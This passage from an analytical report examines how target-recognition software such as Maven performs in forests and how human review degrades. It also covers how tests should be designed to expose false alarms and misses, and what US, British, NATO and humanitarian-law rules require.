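How well a human check works also depends on whether the software mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses targets. At the loosest setting in the first threshold table, the software reports all five vehicles along with 45 false targets. A soldier who dismissed every report without looking would be right 90% of the time but would miss every vehicle, and people tend to learn to ignore alarms when so many are false. At the strictest setting, the software makes only three reports and misses three of the five vehicles.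 This is dangerous if soldiers stop searching when the software reports nothing, because they will miss those three vehicles too.

### The Maven figures

Project Maven provides the best-known comparison between software and people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes two of the things called Maven. Maven's target recognition software labels objects in images. Maven Smart System is the platform that displays those labels in yellow boxes for people to validate, and it also displays information from many other sources.

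Bloomberg published accuracy figures for Maven in 2024. According to Air Force Times, which attributes them to Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The Kyiv Independent describes the same figures more narrowly, as the rates at which soldiers and Maven identified a tank, and gives Maven's rate in snow as 30%.

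The two descriptions aren't equivalent, and neither defines "correctly". In the first threshold table, the system finds three of five vehicles and raises four false alarms at a setting of 0.7. Its accuracy is 60% if that means the share of targets found, or 43% if it means the share of reports that are right. It is also unclear whether the analysts and the software had the same images, or how long the analysts could look at them. The percentages alone don't give a false alarm rate per square kilometre.

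Manson herself told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. This adds to the doubt about the 84% figure. The figure may come from a later or narrower test, but a buyer would need to know which.

If both figures are detection rates and the errors are independent, a person who reviews only Maven's reports would confirm 84% of 60%, or about half of the tanks. An analyst searching all the same images without help would find 84%. The software can still be worth using because it covers far more ground. If tanks are equally common in both areas, finding half of them in 100 square kilometres yields about six times as many as finding 84% in ten.

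Manson also reports two failures more directly relevant to forests. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after engineers retrained the algorithms on new images of Russian tanks. In more recent work on Chinese ships, the software can recognise a destroyer, but Manson says, without giving a percentage, that its accuracy is still lower than anyone would want.

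In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, says the corps checks Maven by having observers stand over analysts as the software labels something a tank and the analyst agrees. The corps sets a new baseline every 90 days, and Cogbill gave the system a "C" in 2024.

Regularly measuring how often analysts agree with the software is a good idea, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. If the software's label has influenced the analyst, both can make the same mistake and the agreement score will rise. The test needs targets whose identity the organisers already know.

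Soldiers can notice when the software's overall performance is getting worse, even if they miss some individual errors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who saw Maven's performance decline as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

### Time and learned trust

The corps wants to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each selecting or dismissing a target. Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if two people had to agree on each one.

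That may be enough time to check a tank in a field. Under trees, the Linz group's drone needed about 30 seconds to photograph a 30-metre line, not counting the flight there. A second look at a doubtful shape would take most of the reviewer's time, or more than the reviewer has.

Some of the speed comes from passing data faster, which needn't weaken the human check. In the corps's first experiment, in 2020, software found an inflatable tank in the open and passed the target data to a missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this handover took 743 minutes and that the corps later cut it to under one minute. Commanders could give some of the saved time to the people judging the image, but they may not.

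Reviewers can also stop checking carefully as they gain experience with the software. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. She also says that adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock.

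Accepting reports unseen can be sensible in open desert, where the targeter learned the habit, if 95% of the reports there are right. In the hypothetical forest, only 62% are right, and the targeter receives no signal that accuracy has dropped.

The table shows what happens if the original reviewer accepts some reports without examining them. The last column is for the forest that contains half a vehicle on average.

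| Reports accepted unseen | False reports rejected overall | Precision, 5 vehicles | Precision, 0.5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 88% | 42% |
| Half | 40% | 72% | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 8% | 64% | 15% |
| All | 0% | 62% | 14% |

In every row, a person has approved every attack. An official record of approvals would look the same for all four reviewers.

### Tracks leading into a tree line

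A person who has time can use evidence that the software does not use. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone developer, gives an example in Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота*. A tank drives into a strip of trees, out of the drone's view. Software trained to recognise armoured vehicles may detect nothing, but an operator notices the tank's track marks and works out where it went.

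Kuzyakin thinks existing AI won't match a trained operator at the front in the near future, though he cites no trial. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, says in the Air Force Times article that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the strike decision to the operator. An operator using such software has to search for targets as well as check the ones it reports.

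Software could in principle handle Kuzyakin's example. If the drone filmed the tank driving into the trees, a program could record where it disappeared. If not, engineers could train a network to find track marks and follow them to the trees. They would need images of tracks where someone had confirmed what was at the end, and those are harder to collect than pictures of tanks.

Tracks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because forestry machines leave them too. Suppose tracks lead to 60% of the military vehicles in the hypothetical forest and 10% of the rocks and trunks. Keeping only the reports with tracks would leave 2.43 true reports and 0.25 false ones, a precision of 91%. But in the harsher version with four forestry machines, precision would be 48% if tracks also led to 60% of those machines. The rule would also discard 40% of the military vehicles that the software had found.

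An experienced operator might distinguish a tank's tracks from a tractor's, or remember that loggers had been working in the area. Software could learn from images to distinguish the tracks, but it would need other records to account for the loggers. An opponent could mislead both the operator and the software by making false tracks, and old tracks could lead either of them to a place the tank had left.

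### The right place with the wrong status

A reviewer can confirm the object and its position and still approve a mistaken strike. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

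The newspaper's account of 21 September draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whose full report has not been released. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. The US had identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier. Its entry in Maven Smart System gave the right location but kept that classification, which was years out of date.

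None of these findings attributes the strike to image recognition. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites officials who blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also calls it a human error, apparently caused by faulty historical data. The September account gives software a larger role, since the officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

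An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The same error could happen in a forest within days. A drone might correctly find military trucks in a clearing on Monday, but the trucks leave on Tuesday and a family shelters there on Thursday. A reviewer who only checks the coordinates against Monday's report will find that they match and won't learn that the trucks have left or that a family is there.

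### What makes a check effective

The most useful addition to a human check is evidence whose errors have a different cause. Suppose a second sensor keeps 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, a ratio of 8. If its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, multiplying this ratio by the reviewer's gives 36, and precision in the forest with five vehicles reaches 98%. However, only 2.9 of the five vehicles are still reported.

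The ratios can't be multiplied if both checks fail on the same tractor. A thermal camera could show that a radar blob is a warm vehicle without showing who owns it. Intercepted radio traffic might help identify the owner, because its errors have little to do with foliage. In Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Российский боец одним дроном уничтожил скрывавшийся месяцами танк Abrams ВСУ*, a Russian soldier claims that an intercepted conversation led his unit to a tank that others had sought among the trees for months. The claim is unverified, but it illustrates the kind of source a reviewer needs. A current map or a recent image could similarly help a reviewer check the status of a building.

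More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to get such evidence. If the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, a reviewer too busy to respond in time approves it by default, whereas if the attack requires approval, the same delay means missing a chance to hit the target.

Reviewers' right to refuse a target also needs protection. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led the 18th Airborne Corps, judged Maven's progress by the efficiency of targeting. That was a sensible way to develop a platform, but if commanders judge reviewers by how many targets they approve, each refusal counts against the reviewer. The same pressure weakens an optional check. The US military has a procedure called target vetting that tests the intelligence behind a target, and The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the strikes on Iran.

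Showing reviewers known error rates could help them decide when to be suspicious. The network's confidence isn't enough, since the Air Force's missile-finding program reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. A more useful display would give the detection and false alarm rates from tests in similar conditions, and the precision these rates imply for several plausible numbers of targets. For the hypothetical forest, it would show a precision of 62% for five vehicles and 14% for half a vehicle. If nobody had tested the software in summer woodland, the display would show that instead of a percentage.

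The display could also withhold the label until the reviewer has named the object, as the aircraft experiments do with their advice. This takes a few seconds per report, but it gives the reviewer their own judgement to compare with the label and the army a record of how often the two disagree.

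## How to design a test that exposes the errors

The error rates on such a display have to come from tests in conditions like the mission's. Most published tests of recognition software leave out the conditions in which it is most likely to fail. A better test starts with a written claim that its results could disprove.

### A claim that can fail

The claim "finds vehicles under trees" is too vague to test well, because a single detection would confirm it. A testable claim might be that the system reports at least 90% of parked military trucks of six listed models and makes fewer than 0.01 false reports per square kilometre when used from May to September, in forest with a leaf area index of up to 4 and at depression angles of 30 to 60 degrees. Stating the conditions also makes clear what the claim doesn't cover, such as moving trucks or a forest in snow.

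The claim must also specify a single threshold. Otherwise a developer could measure detection at a loose threshold and false alarms at a strict one, and publish two good figures that the system can't achieve together. The claim also needs counting rules, such as how close a reported position must be to the vehicle to count as a detection (10 metres in the Swedish radar tests) and whether reporting a decoy counts as a false alarm. If testers settle these rules after seeing the results, they can turn a failure into a pass.

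### What to put in the forest

The test needs forests and individual vehicles that the developer never used in training. New pictures of an old site aren't enough, since a network can recognise the site instead of the vehicle.

Some of the test forests should contain no targets. Any target reported in them is a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is easy to measure. Testers can also use empty forests to see how operators behave after hours without a real target, as long as nobody tells the operators which forests are empty.

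Other areas should contain forestry machines, family cars, tents and volunteers sheltering under tarpaulins. If the system uses change detection, some of these have to arrive after the earlier image is taken. Testers should record how many of each kind were present as well as how many the system reported, because two reported tractors could be two out of two or two out of 200.

An opposing team should be free to hide the trucks with nets and paint, set out dummies, and try again after seeing what the system reported. Testers should score these trials separately because the team chooses hard cases on purpose. Its success rate partly measures its skill and doesn't show how often the system would miss an ordinary truck.

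The test should cover every step up to a simulated attack, with ordinary soldiers working at their usual pace. Testers should record the software's reports separately from the soldiers' decisions so they can tell whether the software or the soldiers made an error.

The developer shouldn't have access to the test data. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) lists independence among the critical lessons from three years of regular evaluations in MSTAR, the US radar recognition programme. Tests on the public MSTAR images lack this independence because, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note, researchers know both the training and the test images in advance.

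The format of the image files can also reveal the answers to a test. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a test package built from the MSTAR images. The package strips the image files of information that software wouldn't have in the field, and its instructions tell users not to exploit the recorded site, time or coordinates. But all the images are public, so the results still depend on the users' honesty.

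### The MSTAR operating conditions

MSTAR also produced a scheme for deciding which conditions to vary. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain the need for it in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*. Software that compares new images with measured examples can handle only the situations in its reference data. MSTAR was instead developing software that predicted how a vehicle would look in a given situation, so it needed tests that went beyond the reference data.

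In 1998 Timothy Ross of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues described standard experiments for the public images. Under the standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. The extended operating conditions change something important between training and testing, such as the depression angle, the position of the turret, the version of the vehicle or how much of it is visible.

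Wise and colleagues sort the conditions into three groups. The table shows which conditions in each group vary across the public images, and some that a forest test would have to add.

| Group | Varied in the public images | Missing for a forest search |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Individual vehicle, version, fuel barrels, added armour, turret and hatches | Nets, mud, engine temperature, close parking, decoys |
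| Sensing | Depression angle, artificial noise | Other sensors and wavelengths, jamming, errors in the flight path |
| Environment | Two collections, in Alabama in September 1995 and Florida in November 1996 | Season, canopy, tree species, moisture, civilian traffic |

The environment group is the weakest, although it matters most under trees. The pictures with vehicles come from both Alabama and Florida, but those without vehicles all come from Alabama. A detector trained on them could therefore get some of its score by distinguishing the two locations instead of detecting vehicles.

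The target group has less variety than it appears to. Only three of the 23 individual objects appear with moved parts such as turrets or hatches, and none of those images was taken at the usual depression angle of 15 to 17 degrees.

The test package includes false targets. Its designers ran a simple detector over 100 scenes without target vehicles and collected about 1,160 places that looked like targets. They sorted these into six kinds, including small buildings and vehicles, isolated trees and rocks, and the edges of roads and woods. A bulldozer, a military truck and an artificial test object also serve as confusers.

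The package's "target-poor" test still has targets in 30% of the images. In the hypothetical forest with five vehicles in 100 square kilometres, only about 8% of the detector's reports were real, so the test would far overstate the detector's precision there. None of the package's ten ready-made tests includes people, decoys made by an opponent, or an operator who has to act on the result.

### Controls that show why a score is high

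A good score doesn't show which parts of the image the software relied on. Shaya recommends also publishing the background-only and vehicle-only scores, which require two extra training runs for each setting.

Shaya kept the black masking square the same size for every vehicle so that it couldn't reveal the type, and adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels. Shaya also recommends the position-only check when vehicles aren't centred in the images.

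A buyer usually can't retrain a finished product, but testers can do something similar outdoors. They can record each hiding place with a truck in it and again after the truck has left. If the system still reports a target there, it is reacting to the place. They can also swap the vehicles, so that the tank stands in the birch wood and the truck in the pines. Wheel tracks could cause false reports at an empty hiding place, so testers should also drive a truck in and out of some places without ever parking there.

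Testers should break the results down by viewing angle and canopy. For angles, Shaya recommends stating how far the test angle is from the nearest training angle and whether the amount of training data stayed the same. For canopy, measuring the leaf area index above each hiding place is better than using the word "dense", which means different things to different people.

Combining results from open ground and woodland can also hide errors in confidence scores. Suppose a network always gives 85% confidence. It is right on 720 of 800 vehicles in the open (90%) and on 130 of 200 under trees (65%). Overall it is right 850 times in 1,000, so its calibration looks perfect, but under trees it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

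### How much ground and how many vehicles

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of F per square kilometre, the chance of getting none in an area of A square kilometres is exp(−F × A). With a rate of 0.01 and an area of 300 square kilometres, this is exp(−3), or 5%. So if a system searches 300 square kilometres without a false alarm, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.01. This means that the test passes a system with a rate of 0.01 or worse at most one time in twenty.

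The test may need to cover even more ground. For 90% precision in the hypothetical forest with five vehicles, the false-alarm rate must be at most 0.0045 per square kilometre, and showing this takes 666 square kilometres without a false alarm. If the forest contains half a vehicle on average, it takes about 6,660 square kilometres.

A system that detects 90% of vehicles has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of detecting n in a row. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 29, so 29 detections in a row show a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, showing that the system accepts fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as targets requires testing it on 299 of them without an error.

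A test that allows no errors needs the least testing, but it fails many good systems. The table shows the effect of allowing one or two errors. The "good system" has half the permitted error rate, meaning 0.005 false alarms per square kilometre or 95% detection.

| Errors allowed | Area to show fewer than 0.01 false alarms per km² | Chance that a good system passes | Vehicles to show 90% detection | Chance that a good system passes |
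|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 km² | 22% | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 474 km² | 31% | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 630 km² | 39% | 61 | 41% |

The testers have to choose the row before the test. If they plan for no errors in 300 square kilometres but extend the search to 474 when they get one false alarm, a system with a rate of exactly 0.01 false alarms per square kilometre has an almost 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

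Repeated attempts cause a bigger problem. A system with a detection rate of exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of finding 29 vehicles in a row. If a developer tries 20 versions with that detection rate, and the versions' errors are unrelated, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. This is another reason to keep the test data secret.

These figures are for one set of conditions. Four seasons, three canopy densities and four viewing angles make 48 combinations, which would take 1,392 trials at 29 vehicles each. If each combination also needed its own 300 square kilometres to measure false alarms, the search would cover 14,400 square kilometres, about the area of Northern Ireland.

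With 48 cells, some results will mislead. A system with 90% detection in every cell would pass about two of them by luck, while one with 99% detection in every cell would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. A sensible plan therefore sets a rule for the whole table in advance and uses new vehicles and places to retest cells with doubtful results.

### Why repeated passes count for less

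The calculations assume independent trials. Photographing one truck in one hiding place 29 times gives 29 results, but the same branch may hide the same part of the truck each time. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then m results are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 29 photographs are worth 1.9, and no number of photographs is worth more than 2.

In the Swedish radar experiment, the 24 image pairs in the table that Lundberg and colleagues published have an average of 4 false alarms each, with a range of 0 to 29. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the variance of these counts would be close to their average, but it is about 32, eight times as large. The 144 square kilometres of images therefore give roughly as much information about the average rate as 18 square kilometres would under those conditions.

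Nearly all of the excess variance comes from the pair with 29 false alarms. Without it, the variance is only 1.3 times the average. A smaller test using six pairs chosen at random from the 24 would leave out this pair three times in four, and the system would then seem better and more consistent.

The figure of 18 square kilometres covers only the variation between flights over one site, and another 100 flights over Vidsel wouldn't show how the rate varies between forests. Thirty separate woods of ten square kilometres each would show that better than one forest of 300 square kilometres.

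### What models and simulation can save

A statistical model can reduce the number of trials by using results from one cell to help estimate another. For detection, a simple choice is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + season + canopy + angle

where p is the probability of detection in a cell. The model needs one number for a, three for the seasons, two for the canopies and three for the angles. That makes nine numbers instead of 48 separate detection rates. If the model is right, about 261 trials spread evenly over the cells give roughly the same average precision for the estimates as 1,392 trials analysed cell by cell.

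However, the simple model gives a change of angle the same effect under every canopy, while the formula for gaps in leaves predicts that denser canopies hide proportionally more of the ground as the angle increases. Moving the camera from directly overhead to 60 degrees off vertical reduces the visible ground from 61% to 37% under bare branches, but from 14% to 2% under summer leaves. The simple model would probably overestimate performance for an oblique view in summer, one of the cells that most need a reliable figure.

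A better model for cameras could use the calculated share of visible ground, which combines the effects of leaves and viewing angle. The testers should still leave a few difficult cells out of the model, predict their results, and then fly them to check the predictions.

Another way to reduce the number of trials comes from tests of metal detectors for mine clearance. *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance* (Gaal, 2007) proposes designs based on the Graeco-Latin square. Four operators, four devices, four soils and four time slots can combine in 256 ways. The square uses 16 of these, chosen so that each operator uses each device once, each device is tested on each soil once, and every other pair of factors is balanced in the same way. This allows a fair comparison of the devices with a sixteenth of the runs.

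In a forest test, the four factors could be season, viewing angle, woodland and vehicle type. The 16-run design works well for measuring the separate effect of each factor, but it can miss a failure that occurs only under a particular combination, such as one truck type seen obliquely in summer. Testers could use the 16 runs to find the conditions that matter most, then run the remaining trials under those conditions.

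Simulation also helps find weak points, because it can turn a turret through every angle or add leaves in small steps with little effort. *Performance prediction of quantized SAR ATR algorithms* calls it intractable to sample every combination of such details in a set of test images, so it calculates the expected performance of two relatively simple recognition methods from the amount of noise, treating their scores as normally distributed. A neural network's scores for targets under branches probably don't follow such a simple rule.

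A simulated forest contains only the clutter its programmers thought of, and it could easily leave out equipment faults like those Palm and colleagues blamed for some of the Swedish false alarms. Searching 300 simulated square kilometres without a false alarm therefore can't replace the real search. Simulation also can't show how a tired soldier or an inventive opponent will behave.

### Retraining reopens the question

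Retraining changes the network's weights, which can affect its performance on any kind of image. A version retrained to find striped trucks might get worse at finding plain ones under spruce. The old test results can still guide what to check, but they don't establish the new version's error rates.

The easiest check is a regression test, in which testers run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one finds 920. The new version might have found 60 vehicles that the old one missed, but missed 40 that the old one found. If 30 of those 40 stood under spruce, the new version would be worse for an army fighting in a spruce forest, even though it finds more vehicles overall.

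Regression tests on recordings can cover all 48 cells overnight, but they have two limits. Developers gradually learn which changes raise the score, so testers need a second, secret set of recordings for final decisions and have to replace part of it regularly. Recordings also can't fully test a drone that chooses its own path, because if the new version flies closer to a doubtful object, the recording has no images from there. Testers therefore need some new flights after each important update, both in the conditions the update was meant to improve and in a random sample of the others.

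Some software keeps learning in the field, so two drones that start with the same software may soon differ. Testers then have to assess how the software learns as well as its starting version. To do this, the package described by Wise and colleagues gives the software one image at a time, records its answer, and only then supplies the correct answer for it to learn from. The package scores each quarter of a test separately, so users can check whether the software is improving.

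The score is (E + 1 − D)/2, where E is the error in the stated confidence and D is the area under the ROC curve. A lower score is better. A system with E = 0.1 and D = 0.9 scores 0.1, but so does one with E = 0.2 and D = 1, so the test results should also list E and D separately.

The package treats the human analysts' answers as always correct. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic version would include analysts' mistakes. These mistakes matter a lot under trees, because an analyst who confirms a tractor as a tank teaches the software to repeat the error.

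Monitoring during use can catch some failures that the tests missed. If the software's tested rate is 0.025 false alarms per square kilometre, searching 40 square kilometres should produce one on average. Four or more would occur by chance only 2% of the time, so that count is a reasonable trigger for suspending the software and investigating. To count false alarms, the army would have to check what was at each reported place. To monitor misses, it could hide some of its own trucks without telling the operators, and have someone review a random sample of images in which the software marked nothing.

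### What mine detection already does

Mine clearers have a written procedure for blind tests of detectors for hidden objects. *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), an agreement on testing metal detectors, came from a workshop of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and isn't an official standard. The Estonian catalogue lists it as withdrawn since 2016, while the British catalogue still lists it as current.

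In the blind test, an operator searches a strip of ground one metre wide without knowing where the targets are. CEN requires at least 28 targets in each type of soil, with at least seven identical ones at any given depth. At least three operators, and preferably six, use each type of detector. Each operator repeats the test with each detector.

The 28 targets are close to the 29 calculated above. Finding all 28 gives 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 89.9%. But finding all seven targets of one type at one depth shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate for that combination is above 65%. Three operators who each search twice produce 168 results, but all from the same 28 buried objects.

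Many of the rules prevent operators from finding the targets without the equipment being tested. The organisers rake the ground to remove signs of digging, and inspect it daily in case rain has exposed more. The practice area is away from the test lanes. Operators change direction on each pass, which makes it harder to remember where the targets were, and they may not watch one another. A forest test needs similar rules to keep wheel tracks and broken branches from revealing the targets, and to stop soldiers from telling one another where the targets are.

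The same counting rules also apply. A marker counts as a detection only within a set distance of a target, and the organisers dig up the targets afterwards to confirm their positions. If false alarms keep occurring at one spot, they look there for a forgotten piece of metal and, if they find one, drop the affected reports. In a forest, the equivalent might be an abandoned car. The testers should identify it but still count it as a false alarm, because an army would meet abandoned cars too.

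Mine clearers also measure soil conditions. The agreement calls for measurements of the soil's magnetic and electrical properties at least once in every quarter of a square metre where possible, and again after rain. A second part, CEN's *Humanitarian mine action* (2008), gives procedures for judging how soil affects detectors. In a forest test, canopy measurements would serve the same purpose and would be repeated after the leaves open or fall.

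However, the basic mine-detection test is a poor model for testing false alarms. The organisers cut the vegetation and remove all other metal from the lanes, so the test mainly measures whether the detector reacts to the soil. Thicker vegetation, rougher ground and metal clutter are optional, but a forest test should include all three from the start.

The mine test deliberately includes the human factor. Gaal describes reliability as depending on the device's physical capability, field conditions and the person using it. Physical capability sets the upper limit, and the other two generally lower the result. Likewise, a score on clean images is only an upper limit for software that searches forests.

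Gaal also reports that such results go out of date quickly. An international project launched in 1998 tested 29 mine detection devices, but several new models were on sale by the time it published its findings in 2000. Recognition software can change much faster, so the recorded data and test sites may stay useful longer than any particular score.

Mine clearers can tolerate far more false alarms than the users of a weapon can. According to Gaal, they often investigate several hundred signals from scrap metal before they find a mine, and each of these means some digging. A weapon with the same precision would attack several hundred wrong targets for every correct one.

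## What current rules require and what a testing standard should contain

The main US, British and NATO documents on weapons that use recognition software all call for testing, but none sets a maximum false alarm rate or a minimum probability of detection.

### What the military rules demand

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions and against opponents who take countermeasures, in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request operator input. After a software change, regression tests must show that the safety features still work.

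The directive leaves all the figures to each weapons programme. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are generally exempt from this review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive to reflect the rapid progress of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article quotes the directive's requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In his memorandum, Trump also asked for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, Edwards reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). The revised directive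 had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The update may change which weapons need the fullest review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the existing definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays a Bloomberg report on unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas now a person initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Defence secretary Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command,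 and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that work on it was under way by December.

In December 2024, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, ordinary users work with a system under conditions like those of combat. The manual sets no general pass mark for recognition. Testers judge each system against its own programme's requirements, so weaker requirements make the test easier to pass.

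Five months later, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support, on the grounds that much of its work was redundant. Testing continued, because the armed services' own agencies run most of the trials. The office approves their plans and reports independently on the results. If the workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have about twice as many programmes to check. The staffing figures don't show whether the cuts weakened the testing of any particular recognition system, and outsiders now have less chance of finding out.

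Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires testing throughout a system's life, with more senior approval for riskier projects. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use call for AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them. In 2024 NATO added a plan for a shared network of testing facilities. The British and NATO rules would both help with forests if the people defining a system's use specified the season and the canopy, but neither requires them to.

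### What the law of armed conflict requires

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists three duties that apply to any attack: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest treaty text on these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

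Recognition errors bear most directly on the duty of precaution. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. What is feasible depends on the equipment. In the Linz group's tests, a drone that made a second pass over doubtful spots raised no false alarms. If an army's drone can make a second pass in the time available, attacking after only one may breach the duty, even if the software reports high confidence.

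The protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or home is not serving a military purpose. The second rule applies when an object is known to be civilian in type but its use is uncertain. When it is unclear whether a blob is a tank or a tractor, the duty to verify is more relevant.

States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the rule for people applies only where substantial doubt remains. The US military's law of war manual used to say that customary law contained no such presumption, but a 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An object reported by the hypothetical forest system has at least a 38% chance of not being a target, which most people would surely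 call substantial doubt. The network's confidence can't settle the matter, because it may be badly calibrated.

The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, so a classifier that correctly labels someone "soldier" may still be marking an unlawful target. The software would have to recognise an injury or raised hands through leaves, and people surrender in many other ways. Medical vehicles are also protected, but an army ambulance may be an ordinary truck with a red cross painted on it, which long-wave radar can't show.

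Article 36 of the protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that many states already have this legal duty, and the United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. A reviewer needs to know how often a weapon will attack the wrong object, but Article 36 prescribes no tests. It also doesn't settle whether a retrained network counts as a new weapon, or whether the review covers software that only marks targets for a person.

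### Why the law gives no error rate

These rules apply to each attack and to what the attacker knew or should have found out at the time, whereas an error rate describes a long series of attacks. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a tractor for a tank may have broken no law. One who ignores a clear view of a school bus can't excuse the strike because the software is right 99% of the time. The duty of precaution also grows as better sensors make more checks feasible, so a fixed error rate would go out of date.

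In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied something like a fixed limit to artillery when it convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. It treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and used those that fell further away as evidence of unlawful attacks. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre limit because no evidence supported it, though they didn't object to considering accuracy, and a majority acquitted him. In 2007 the same tribunal had convicted Milan Martić partly for rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the rockets couldn't hit specific targets in a city because they were fired from so far away that they could miss by about a kilometre.

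Views differ on whether a low enough error rate could make an autonomous attack lawful. The American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that designers could give a weapon a threshold of doubt, which people would set to suit the circumstances. On this view, a machine can comply with the law if it meets the standard expected of a reasonable soldier. Opponents argue that some of the judgements the law requires aren't measurements. A News reports that the UN human rights office questions whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is concerned that these weapons' behaviour is hard to predict.

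The two sides could agree on a limited use for error rates. A high rate can be enough to show that a weapon is unfit for a place. For example, the hypothetical weapon without a classifier attacks the wrong object 92% of the time, which would be very hard to defend in a forest with loggers in it. Even when a low rate counts in a weapon's favour, someone still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether circumstances have changed since the test.

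### The Geneva text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In September 2026 a group of their experts agreed on a nonbinding text that sets out elements for a future instrument.

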